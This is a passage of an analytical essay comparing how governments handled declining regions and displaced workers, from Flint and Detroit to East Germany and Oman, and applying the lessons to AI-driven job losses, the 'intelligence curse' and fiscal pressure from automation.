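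That failure suggests why better design may not be enough. Leibenluft wants politicians to stop using aid as a bargaining chip, but admits that "try harder" is a poor policy. A programme for all unemployed people would have more voters behind it than one for a single group. It would also avoid giving a well-paid professional who lost a job to AI more help than a cleaner laid off for another reason.

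Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, so that displaced workers would have an organization to defend them. TAA's history gives this some support, because unions filed many of the petitions and helped workers claim benefits. In the 1960s, managers, union officials and outside experts also jointly ran a fund for workers displaced by automation at the meatpacking company Armour, and they improved its help as they learned from early mistakes. But fewer than 6% of private-sector workers now belong to unions, and Brookings researchers found that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members, so Congress would have to give unions a large new role before they had enough members to demand it.

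## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table gives short answers to the five questions for each of the nine cases.

| Case | Who decided | First cuts | Outside money | Vote, protest or leave? | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County Durham villages | Elected county council, with ministers' approval | New building in the villages | National housing grants | Residents could do all three, but had too few votes in the county | The policy ended in 1979; most villages survived, many much reduced |
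| New York | Elected mayor, later under a state control board | Fire companies, then city jobs and pay | Mostly loans | Protest saved some firehouses, mainly in better-connected areas | The Bronx lost about 100,000 homes; the city later rebuilt |
| Liverpool and the coalfields | National ministers and the state coal board | Coal jobs | Incapacity benefits; some regional aid | The miners' strike failed; riots brought Liverpool a minister | Liverpool is growing again; one in six coalfield adults of working age is on out-of-work benefits |
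| Flint | State-appointed managers | Spending on water | Over $1.2 billion in relief, after the damage | The council's vote had no force | Lead exposure, and 12 deaths from Legionnaires' disease |
| Detroit | State-appointed manager and a federal judge | Parks and lights, then retirees' health insurance | Foundation and state money for pensions; federal money for demolition | Pensioners voted on the plan; other residents did not | Much less debt, and a growing population |
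| Yubari | Elected mayor and council, under a national minister | City workers' pay, the library and schools | Large national grants | Protest won small concessions; many people left | Debt almost repaid; about 6,100 people remain |
| East Germany | National government and the Treuhand | Factory jobs | Transfers worth 64% of the region's output in 1991 | People could vote and move west, but not stop a closure | Incomes near western levels; lasting resentment |
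| North-east China | Party leaders and factory managers | State jobs and the welfare attached to them | Small allowances; large grants to local governments | No vote; protest won part payment, and prison for some leaders | Shrinking cities that depend on grants |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Congress and Labor Department officials | The aid itself, in 1981 | Allowances and training for those who qualified | Workers could do all three | Jobs returned to many towns, but the original workers never fully regained their earnings |

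### Patterns and exceptions

In all nine cases, the people who lost most had little power over those who decided. Flint and Detroit were the only places where the elected government lost all its powers. Elections continued as usual in County Durham and New York, but the condemned villages and the burning neighbourhoods had only a small share of the votes. Moving a decision to a higher level of government does not always hurt the people affected, because a wider electorate may take their side. Voters across Michigan rejected the emergency manager law in 2012, though the legislature then passed a replacement.

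When a city needed to borrow again, it usually paid lenders before it funded services. In 1975 New York State turned the city's sales and stock transfer taxes into state revenue and used the money to guarantee the rescue bonds, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *State Oversight* (2012). Investors therefore had a claim on those taxes before the city could spend them on hospitals or firehouses. Yubari repaid its lenders in full. Detroit did not, because a bankruptcy judge could reduce its debts. Few places have used bankruptcy. Only about half of American states allow it, and Bloomberg Government's *Strained Municipalities Struggle as Chapter 9 Usefulness Wanes* (2025) reports five filings in two years. Governments and firms were much slower to pay what they owed workers, most obviously in Liaoyang.

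Payments to individuals mostly outlasted investment in places. Germany's last special aid pact for the eastern states ended in 2019, while eastern pensions continue. Congress repealed its programme for communities hurt by trade within about three years of creating it, but their residents went on drawing disability benefits. The reverse happened in north-east China, where the allowance for laid-off workers was temporary but Beijing still funds most local government spending. The American payments to workers displaced by trade have also lapsed. Payments seem to last longest when everyone in the country can claim them on the same terms, whatever industry they worked in.

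Governments tended to give special help around riots, elections or trade deals. Liverpool got a minister after the Toxteth riots, Yubari won back its cheap bus fares a few months before local elections, and Congress usually expanded trade aid when a president needed votes for a trade deal. But most of the money went out under general rules. Incapacity benefits in the coalfields and pensions in eastern Germany reached people who had never protested, because the law already entitled them to this support.

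### Whether takeovers work

Five of the nine places came under some form of outside control, so it matters whether such control helps. The Center for Investigative Journalism, a newsroom in Puerto Rico, found no central record of American control boards or their results. In a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kobes (2009) counted 119 municipalities that had been under a control board since New York's in 1975. Most large cities in crisis had boards and recovered, but cities in crisis without boards improved too. Boards worked less well in places with fewer than 25,000 people. States had not imposed boards on the places in most need, and cities with boards did no better than similar cities without them.

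The thesis also compares Miami and Washington, DC, which both had boards between 1995 and 2001. In Miami, state and local leaders cooperated, and the improvements lasted. Washington's board had wider powers and helped the city get money from Congress, but residents saw it as a threat to local democracy, and the arguments distracted it from its work. The comparison suggests that a board with fewer powers can achieve more. It also gives some support to *Dictatorships for Democracy*, a law review article that argues critics often overstate how undemocratic takeover boards are.

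In *Decree or democracy?*, Singla, Spreen and Shumberger (2023) matched eight municipalities in Michigan and Pennsylvania that had later takeovers with 40 others that had a financial crisis at the same time but were in states without takeover laws. They compared ten years of audited accounts. Managers balanced budgets better than local officials did, mainly by cutting spending, but several measures of long-term financial health got worse, mostly because the managers sold or privatized public assets. In a summary for the LSE, they conclude that managers did no better or worse overall. Eight takeovers is a small sample, and the comparison cities worked under different state tax rules, a difference that matters a great deal in Michigan. The study did not measure the quality of services.

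American states also take over school districts. Lyon, Bleiberg and Schueler (2024), in *How State Takeovers of School Districts Affect Education Finance, 1990 to 2019*, followed 104 districts that states had taken over. Five years after a takeover, districts were spending roughly $2,000 more per pupil each year. The money came from the state, and most of it went on debt and employee benefits. Three quarters of takeovers were at least partly about money, but the increase was concentrated in districts that states had taken over for other reasons, such as poor test results. Earlier research had found that takeovers produced no average gain in pupils' test scores. So takeovers improved districts' finances where the state also sent money, which it could have done without removing the school board.

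The threat of a takeover may make city governments act sooner, a benefit these studies could miss. In late 1990, during a recession, New York's governor warned the city that its control board might return. Two years later the board's staff judged the mayor's budget sound, and the city kept control (McMahon 2020, *Taking Control*). Mayors can also use a board as an excuse. Mayor Koch complained publicly about New York's board but privately credited it with helping him resist the unions.

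### Why some people did better than others

Six explanations are plausible, and each has at least one case against it.

Western parties wanted East Germans' votes, and East Germans got their wages converted to Deutsche marks at one to one and pensions under the western system. American factory workers' votes mattered too, since job losses affected the presidential elections of 2004 and 2016, but politicians responded with tariffs and let aid for displaced workers lapse. Political influence does not always lead to compensation, especially when a candidate promises to bring the old jobs back.

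Legal claims protected eastern pensioners much better than they protected Liaoyang's workers, who had rights on paper but faced police when they tried to use them. The protection also depends on which court decides. The constitutions of New York and Michigan both protect public pensions. According to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, New York's unions were willing to put up to 40% of the city's pension funds into the rescue bonds in the 1970s because they knew the city would have to make up any losses. In Detroit, a federal judge ruled that bankruptcy law allowed the city to cut pensions anyway.

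Fear of disorder brought money to north-east China. It was also one reason New York's governor wanted to keep the city from going bankrupt, since people remembered the riots of the late 1960s. But disorder did little for the people of the Bronx, who lost insurers and then fire companies after those riots. The payments that protest won were often small or made only once, as in Fushun.

Yubari is the clearest case of creditors' power, because its lenders recovered everything from a small and ageing town. The clearest counterexample is Detroit, where pensioners recovered a larger share of their claims than investors in ordinary bonds, although the pensioners' legal case was no stronger. Even in New York, the banks accepted lower interest and waited longer for their money.

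Race is hard to dismiss as a factor in Michigan. Seamster (2018), in *When Democracy Disappears*, a study of the small city of Benton Harbor, notes that the manager law reached almost every Michigan city with a significant Black population. Lyon and colleagues found that takeovers brought no extra spending to majority-Black school districts. They suggest that party politics explains part of this, because Republican governors were more likely to be in office when states took over these districts. Governments have also treated places harshly where race played no part, as in County Durham and Yubari.

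National wealth helps explain Germany's generosity. But the United States is far richer per person than China, and it let its aid for workers who lost jobs to trade end while China kept funding its north-east.

The explanation that fits the record best is that support lasted where national law entitled everyone to it and courts enforced that law. This accounts for the long flows of money to eastern Germans and the British coalfields. Claims on a single city or factory were much weaker. But nine cases are too few to tell six explanations apart. East Germans, for example, had votes, legal claims, a rich payer and the option of moving west all at once, so their case supports several explanations equally well.

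### Cities that famous cases leave out

Detroit and Liverpool are well known because they declined so badly. *The World's Rust Belts* (Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli, 2023) examines how typical they are, using data on 1,993 cities in France, Germany, Britain, Italy, Japan and the United States. It treats a city as a former manufacturing hub if, in the year its country's manufacturing employment peaked, the city was in the top third nationally for the share of jobs in manufacturing. It counts a hub as recovered if its total employment grew at least as fast as the national average from that year to 2010.

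By this test, 34% of the hubs recovered. The share was 47% in Germany but only 17% in the United States, where four of the nine cases come from. If an industrial past made no difference, perhaps half of the hubs would have kept up with the average, or somewhat fewer if a few booming cities raised it. German hubs therefore did about as well as other German cities, while American hubs did much worse than other American cities.

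Education explains part of the difference. Before the peak, cities with many and few college graduates grew at similar rates. Afterwards, each extra percentage point of graduates in a city's workforce at the peak was associated with employment growth about three percentage points faster per decade. Growing cities might simply attract graduates, so Gagliardi and colleagues predicted each city's share of graduates from its driving distance to colleges that existed decades before the peak. Cities near old colleges may have had other advantages, but the result agrees with another American study they cite, which compared counties where the state had put a teacher-training college with counties where it had put an asylum. That study found that a regional university softened the effect of losing factories.

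Pittsburgh lost most of its steel industry and was among the fastest-declining cities in the American Rust Belt by the 1970s. Its two large universities helped attract employers in medical research, technology and education, whose jobs offset the manufacturing losses. This kind of recovery would be less reliable if AI replaced graduates as well. Aylesham in Kent and Hamsterley Colliery in County Durham coped because their residents could reach jobs in nearby towns. When Hamsterley's pit closed in 1968, only 60 of its 220 miners lived in the village, and the expected fall in population did not come, according to the local MP, who was arguing in Hansard for new houses there.

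Other places kept their elected governments through a financial crisis, including the 40 that Singla and colleagues used for comparison. A list of mostly famous failures cannot show how often this works, or how often a declining city needs a rescue.

### Living without work

A city can also recover its jobs without re-employing the people who lost them, as happened in the American towns that competed with China. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, covers how people fare without an ordinary paid job. It brings together studies of unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states.

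Losing a job involuntarily does lasting harm, even in a country with generous benefits. A Danish study of plant closures found that workers were 79% more likely to die in the year they lost their jobs, and still 11% more likely 20 years later. If two in every 1,000 would normally die in a year, a 79% increase means between three and four would. Public support seems to reduce the harm. Plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, though the two groups differ in their attitudes to work as well as their benefits. Within the United States, more generous unemployment benefits reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide risk.

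Most retirees, by contrast, are satisfied with their lives. Between 20 and 30% feel they were forced to retire, and they report worse physical and mental health than those who chose to, even after researchers allow for income and earlier health. Mothers at home who wanted a job were worse off than mothers who worked only for the money and would rather have stayed at home. Chan and colleagues conclude that having a choice matters as well as having an income. They are probably right, but these comparisons may exaggerate the effect of choice. Illness and layoffs push people into retirement and also make them unhappy, and unhappy people may be quicker to say they had no choice.

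People may feel better once others no longer expect them to have a job, even if they have not found work or chosen a new life. When unemployed Germans reached retirement age and became pensioners, they grew more satisfied with their lives, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when people passed the age for early retirement. Early retirement may have spared some older East Germans the stigma of unemployment in a way that job-creation schemes could not.

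Living among other jobless people can also reduce the shame of being out of work. British research found that unemployment hurt less when a person's partner, or others of the same sex in the region, were out of work too. But being out of work raised death rates more where local unemployment was high, so having many jobless neighbours did not necessarily protect people in the coalfields.

Work also gives people things that money does not replace. In the 1980s the psychologist Marie Jahoda listed five: a structure to the day, contact with others, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. Her critic David Fryer thought unemployment did most of its harm through the loss of income. An Australian study that tested both ideas found that money worries mattered most, followed by some of the benefits on Jahoda's list. In American and Swedish studies, between 85 and 89% of lottery winners kept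 working, though many of the Swedish winners used the money to take time off or shorten their hours.

An hour or two of volunteering a week measurably benefits older people. Public jobs can help younger people. Men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed them on environmental projects during the Depression, lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes. Chan and colleagues infer that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would fall well short by itself. This conclusion is less certain than the finding that involuntary job loss is harmful, because they left out the trials of basic income, which are the most direct evidence.

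People without work can be content but insecure if they depend on a single payer. After a late-life divorce, American women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, largely because many women had given up paid work to raise children. Most employed citizens of the Gulf states once had secure, well-paid government jobs, and public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private-sector employees. When oil prices fell in the 2010s, governments there reduced subsidies on necessities and often responded to protests with more repression.

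## The argument that AI would end governments' need for their people

The Gulf monarchies that cut subsidies when oil prices fell are rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxing their people's work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse (2025) that advanced AI would push every government towards the same position. The nine cases cannot test this directly, because in each the wider state still needed most of its people to work, pay taxes and staff its offices. Oil states are a closer test, since their rulers can grow rich without most of their subjects' labour.

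### The intelligence curse, premise by premise

The argument has five steps:

1. Governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling.
2. In an economy with many industries, a government raises more money when its people are more productive. It therefore has a reason to build schools and roads, run fair courts and provide a safety net.
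3. A government that lives on oil gets its money without doing any of this, and often neglects its people.
4. AI that could replace most workers would resemble oil more than it resembles the steam engine. It needs huge amounts of capital, a few companies and states would control it, and its owners could profit while employing very few people.
5. Governments would then lose their financial reason to invest in people, and people without earnings would have little power to demand anything.

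Drago and Laine expect AI's effect to be stronger than oil's. An oil state still needs people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could do much of that work, and it would not run out. In their example, parents may always prefer a human teacher, but a government that didn't need educated workers would have less reason to pay for one.

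Drago and Laine also suggest that one sign of the curse starting would be other countries' budgets beginning to depend on AI companies as Norway's and Saudi Arabia's depend on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while company taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. A government could tax the AI companies and share out the money, but Drago and Laine fear that it would fall behind rivals that did not.

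The claim about motives is too strong if it covers only money. When British ministers cut benefits after 2010, they spared pensioners, most of whom had stopped working for good. Drago and Laine can reply that pensioners vote, which is the other half of their first premise. But then people would have to lose their political power as well as their economic value, and the argument depends on the loss of economic value leading to the loss of political power.

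Drago and Laine defend this link with historical examples in The Intelligence Curse. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could have weapons made from it, and they dominated. Iron was common enough to arm large armies, and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine also cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies became strict hierarchies, while industrial states needed educated workers and gave them more freedom. These examples make the link plausible, but the changes took generations, and Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist such pressure.

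### How a state could stop depending on its citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone intends the outcome. They argue that citizens influence a state deliberately, through elections and public consultations, and also because the state depends on them to do its work. They think this dependence may matter more, though it is harder to notice because no state has ever run without people's work.

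Their chapter on states describes three ways governments depend on their people. The first is tax, and their reasoning there matches Drago and Laine's. The second is security. Police officers and soldiers come from the population they control, so they can refuse orders or stand aside while a government falls. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons would not refuse orders, and a state that could predict protests might stop them before they grew. The third is the law, which officials and judges apply with some discretion. If AI systems drafted and interpreted laws, the laws might become too complicated for anyone to use without AI.

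Governments would have ordinary reasons to make each of these changes. AI could be cheaper than officials, rival states would be adopting it, and AI systems do not take bribes or build their own power bases. In the milder outcome, crime falls, services improve and people may grow richer. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, so voters can change less. In the harsher outcome, the state treats its people as a nuisance to manage.

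Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not show that any state has gone far in this direction. Parts of what they describe do have precedents, such as in Flint, where residents could still vote but a state appointee held the power.

### Why Oman built schools and Equatorial Guinea did not

The oil states did not all treat their people the same way. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) begins with two countries that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Most people there are still extremely poor, while the president's circle controls the oil money. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Equatorial Guinea because its oil boom began only in the 1990s, though the boom had lasted well over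 a decade by 2010.

Oil income alone did not make Oman's government spend generously on its people. When the country struck oil in the 1960s, its ruler, Sultan Said, refused to share the income. The 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. Said believed that schooling led to rebellion and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

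A rebellion had started in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. By 1968 its leaders were openly Marxist and wanted to free the whole country, and another group began organizing in the cities. In July 1970, with the rebels gaining ground, Said's son Qaboos took power with British support. He and the British thought only development could prevent a revolution. Public spending more than doubled by 1971. Between 1970 and 1973, the number of schools rose from three to 68 and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Qaboos also kept building up the army, which had defeated the rebels by 1976.

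Eibl and Hertog then tested the pattern worldwide. They identified countries where a mass movement had seriously threatened to replace the regime and compared each with a weighted mix of countries that had faced no such threat, the method used for Flint's schools. In oil-rich countries, such a threat led to more equal health care and education, and raised secondary school enrolment by about 15 percentage points over the following 15 years. Separatist movements had no consistent effect, probably because improving services everywhere doesn't satisfy people who want their own country. Threats to regimes without oil did not reliably improve welfare either, since those governments had less money to spend.

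The finding has limits. The effect showed up for left-wing movements but not for the small, mixed group of religious and right-wing ones. Physical repression also rose after every kind of threat, so rulers were handing out benefits and locking people up at the same time, as officials did in north-east China. Eibl and Hertog did not test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat spend less on their people than rulers without oil, which is the comparison the intelligence curse argument depends on.

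The study nevertheless supports one of Drago and Laine's main points, that rulers with independent income share it when they fear their people. It also raises the question of whether people could still frighten a government that had advanced AI. Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on that fear. The government would still have an incentive to neglect people. It could take the benefits back once the danger had passed. With better surveillance and cheap armed drones, it might not need to fear a revolt at all.

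The evidence from Oman counts against the second objection. The left-wing movements there had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government still provides generous services. Eibl and Hertog explain that welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them gives opponents something to organize around. But this explanation also assumes that opponents can organize, so it does little to answer the third objection, which is the strongest of the three.

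### Norway, and whether the resource curse exists

Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. The economist Steinar Holden, who advised the Norwegian finance ministry, points out that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and an active press. Drago and Laine conclude that few countries could copy Norway. They cite Masi and Ricciuti's finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

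That study is reassuring for rich democracies, which would be getting AI after building their institutions, as Norway did with oil. Drago and Laine worry that democracy is in retreat around the world, but Germany or Canada starts from a much better position than Congo did.

Norway has a different weakness as a model, which is that its government still needs its workers. Oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue, and the rest comes mainly from an ordinary economy in which Norwegians work and pay taxes. The country shows that a democracy can manage a large windfall, but not how a government would behave if it could do without its workers.

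Scholars also disagree about how common the curse is. Most studies have found that oil-rich countries spend less on health and education and have worse results. But Eibl and Hertog note that many of these studies compare countries with similar output per person, and oil itself raises output. For example, a poor country with 50% of its teenagers in school might find oil, triple its output per person, and see enrolment rise to 60%. A country that reached the same output through manufacturing might have 90% in school. Comparing the two would suggest that oil lowered enrolment by 30 points, although it raised enrolment by 10. A few studies that control only for conditions before the oil have found that it improves health and education.

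Researchers similarly disagree about whether oil keeps dictators in power. Some found no effect in data going back to the nineteenth century. Others replied that the effect began around 1980, after governments in developing countries had taken over oil profits that foreign companies used to keep. If they are right, it matters who collects the income. AI profits would go first to companies, and governments would receive only what they managed to tax.

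The resource curse is therefore a tendency that some governments have avoided, and researchers have probably overstated its average effect. It is still a fair warning about what rulers can do when they have money and little to fear.

### Voters, pensions and abundance

Rich democracies already support tens of millions of people who don't work. Eastern Germany's pensioners and Britain's former miners had little left to offer the state as workers, but they had legal rights, and they or their allies could vote.

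The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* makes the case that AI would make this support easier to provide. Governments limit benefits because money is short and because they worry that generous payments discourage work. Both concerns would weaken if machines produced far more and employers needed less labour. Rich countries already know how to tax and pay benefits, and politicians who want to win elections have a strong reason to share the gains.

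The case is persuasive for people who have a vote in a rich country. The article's outlook for everyone else is much worse. Almost every country that has escaped poverty started by making clothes for richer ones, and robots could close off that route. Demand for immigrant workers would fall too. A poor country might have only its minerals left to sell, and whoever controlled the government would collect the income, which would make coups more tempting. If AI companies pay their taxes in the United States, a garment worker in Bangladesh has no vote on how to spend the money, and few rich countries have sent large sums abroad for long.

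Drago and Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse that the vote in rich countries depends on people being needed. Citizens can remove their leaders because the leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people". Abundance might keep people comfortable, they argue, but people would be relying on an arrangement in which they had no power, and greed has no natural limit. Better technology for cooperation might help societies resist these pressures, but Drago and Laine expect AI to replace workers first.

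Kulveit and colleagues add that benefits can themselves weaken citizens' power over their government. A government that depends on taxes from its people has to keep their cooperation. If everyone lived on payments funded by AI companies, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. This objection is serious because paying everyone an income is the usual remedy for lost jobs.

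The historical evidence partly supports both sides. Governments did extend the vote partly because they needed soldiers and educated workers. But once people have the vote, they keep it when their labour loses value. Pensioners are the clearest example, since no democracy has taken the vote from them. However, pensioners have always lived among a working majority who expect to grow old themselves, so their security may depend partly on governments needing those workers.

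Anyone trying to take the vote away or make it meaningless would have to defeat courts, parties, officials and probably the army. That is difficult while people staff these institutions, but it becomes easier if AI does the work. The danger therefore depends less on how many people lose their jobs than on whether the police, the army and the civil service still need human staff, who can refuse orders.

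### A growing economy and a larger deficit

Well before any of that, governments would have to balance their budgets. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, built a model of the European Union's public finances to see whether growth from AI would pay for public services. It rests on a simple sum for the yearly deficit, leaving out interest on debt:

*deficit = public services − taxes on wages − taxes on capital income − taxes on consumption − everything else*

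These figures are all shares of value added, the total that the economy produces. For every €100 of value added in 2023, about €52 went to employees and €48 to owners of capital, who here include the self-employed. Labour income was taxed at 37%, which raised about €19. Capital income was taxed at 19.6%, which raised about €9. Taxes on consumption raised around €16. Services such as health care and education cost €18, and "everything else" includes pensions and other cash benefits.

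When a machine takes over a task, some income moves from wages to capital. Each euro that moves costs the government 17.4 cents, the difference between the two tax rates. In the main scenario, capital takes over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and another 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12.3%, wages by 2.8% and capital income by 23%, so labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 points. The government loses 17.4% of that, or 0.79 points of value added. Public services also become slightly more expensive compared with other things, because they use a lot of labour and wages have risen. This adds 0.09 points, for a total of 0.87 after rounding.

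Tax receipts still grow, but more slowly than the economy, and people with higher incomes want more and better services. The result depends heavily on what the government provides and who owns the machines.

| Assumption | Change in the deficit, in points of value added |
|---|---|
| Services grow with demand, by 11.3% | +0.87 |
| Services grow by 7.3% | None |
| Services do not grow at all | −1.54 |
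| Foreign investors own all the new capital and pay no tax on it in Europe | +2.9 |
| Foreign investors own it but pay tax where they use it, and services grow with demand | +0.8 |

An extra deficit of 0.87 points is about two thirds of what the European Commission expects ageing to add to public spending by 2070. The extra deficit ranges from 0.41 points in Luxembourg to 1.43 in Slovakia, mostly because the gap between tax rates on labour and capital differs by country.

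The problem looks manageable in this scenario. If investors did not respond by moving their money, raising the tax on capital income from 19.6% to about 21.3% would close the deficit. Governments could also save money quietly by raising pensions and other cash benefits only in line with prices. That spending would then fall by about 2 points of value added, more than enough to cover the deficit, but people living on benefits would fall behind the rest of a fast-growing economy. Britain did something similar after 2010.

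These figures are also relevant to the intelligence curse. After this much automation, taxes on labour would still bring in about €17.50 of every €100 of value added, compared with €10.30 from capital. Even in the largest scenario, with four times as much automation of public services and twice as much in the private sector, labour would bring in €15.50 and capital €11.40. A European government in this position would still have a strong financial reason to keep its people healthy, educated and working.

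The model cannot describe what happens if AI does nearly everything. It assumes that everyone who loses a task finds other work at the going wage, so it leaves out unemployment, which would reduce tax receipts and increase spending on benefits. For this reason, Bastani and colleagues expect their results to understate the pressure.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider the more extreme case in which AI can do every essential task. Wages' share of income would then shrink towards zero, and almost all income would go to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital. Ownership is already very unequal. In the United States, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for incomes before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares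 in listed companies.

They conclude that lasting support would have to come from taxing capital or giving everyone a share of it. A share might answer part of Kulveit and colleagues' worry about dependence, since owners' income wouldn't depend on each year's government budget. But property needs courts and police to protect it, and a government that had stopped listening to its citizens could tax or seize their shares.

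### What the job figures show so far

Evidence on job losses from AI in 2026 is mixed. *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas had linked about 49,000 American layoffs to AI by early May, compared with about 55,000 in all of 2025. Some of the technology companies involved were cutting staff to pay for AI equipment rather than replacing them with AI. Unemployment among technology workers was 3.8%, below the national rate of 4.3%.

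Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, a report by researchers at Tufts University, reviews other studies and finds that AI has had little effect on total employment so far. But entry-level jobs that AI can do are probably already declining, and white-collar hiring has fallen in ways that normally happen only in a recession. Early replacement would look like this, and layoff counts would miss it, because it is easier for a company not to hire a graduate than to dismiss an experienced employee.

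The same report estimates that 9.3 million American jobs, about 6% of the total, could disappear within two to five years. Its range runs from 2.7 million to 19.5 million, depending on how fast companies adopt AI. Losing 9.3 million jobs in that time would mean losing between 155,000 and 390,000 a month. Announced layoffs linked to AI were running at around 12,000 a month in early 2026. Hiring freezes would add to that number, but losses would still have to speed up a great deal. The estimate leaves out new jobs that AI creates, because the researchers thought the evidence on these was too weak. It therefore measures jobs at risk and does not forecast how many people will be out of work.

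Many American workers who lost their jobs to Chinese competition never regained their old earnings, even though cheap Chinese parts helped American factories raise their real output by 50% between 2001 and 2024. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects AI to help companies grow in the same way. He may be right about output, but that growth would not determine what happens to the people AI replaces.

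### How AI differs from a factory closing

AI could affect many more people. Chinese competition may have eliminated two million American jobs over more than a decade. The middle estimate for AI is more than four times that within five years, and even the lowest estimate is larger. Job losses from coal closures were also concentrated in the coalfields, so a miner from Aylesham could find work in the next town. If employers everywhere need fewer accountants, an accountant gains little by moving.

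The losses would also fall on different places. Digital Planet expects the heaviest losses among programmers, writers and web designers, and ranks Silicon Valley first among large metropolitan areas. New York, Los Angeles, Washington, San Francisco, Chicago, Dallas and Boston could each lose at least $20 billion a year in income. University towns such as Boulder, Madison and Ann Arbor also rank near the top. Jobs that AI cannot easily do, such as nursing assistance and roofing in mines, employ about 38% of American workers, but they include the lowest-paid work in the country.

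Bhaskar Chakravorti, the Tufts dean behind the index, told Angelo that 14 such areas face more than five times the income loss of traditional manufacturing. The damage would spread to café owners and others who sell to well-paid workers. These cities have advantages Flint lacked, including richer residents and more kinds of employers, but a lasting fall in professional incomes would soon strain their budgets.

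AI could also weaken the places that have paid for everyone else. Western Germany paid for the east, and prosperous British regions for the coalfields, while their own economies were intact. If AI replaced professionals in the richest cities, some of the largest taxpayers would need help themselves. AI would add money to the economy as a whole, which the decline of the coalfields did not, but that money would belong to the owners of AI and computers. Governments would have to find ways of taxing them, and many of the owners would be abroad. Bastani and colleagues' largest deficit comes from this. Growiec and colleagues point out that, for a country without its own AI companies, income that goes to foreign owners is as much out of reach as income that AI systems kept for themselves.

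Workers displaced by AI would start with more influence than miners or car workers had. Chakravorti expects their political activity to be "much more forceful", because they write well and "know their congressman's phone number". The Fletcher School at Tufts, where Digital Planet is based, reports that the states most exposed to AI already legislate on it four times as much as the safest ones. But a federal order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that went ahead with them. Michigan's legislature overruled its cities in much the same way.

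People can have this kind of influence without being needed. Professionals have rarely had to strike, and by the time AI can do their work, a strike would do their employers little harm. They are spread across thousands of companies, and few belong to unions. Eibl and Hertog found that rulers made lasting concessions to organized movements with national aims, but doubted that isolated protests would have the same effect. In a democracy, such a movement could be a political party. Displaced professionals have the money, skills and contacts to build one, and could do so while their votes still count.
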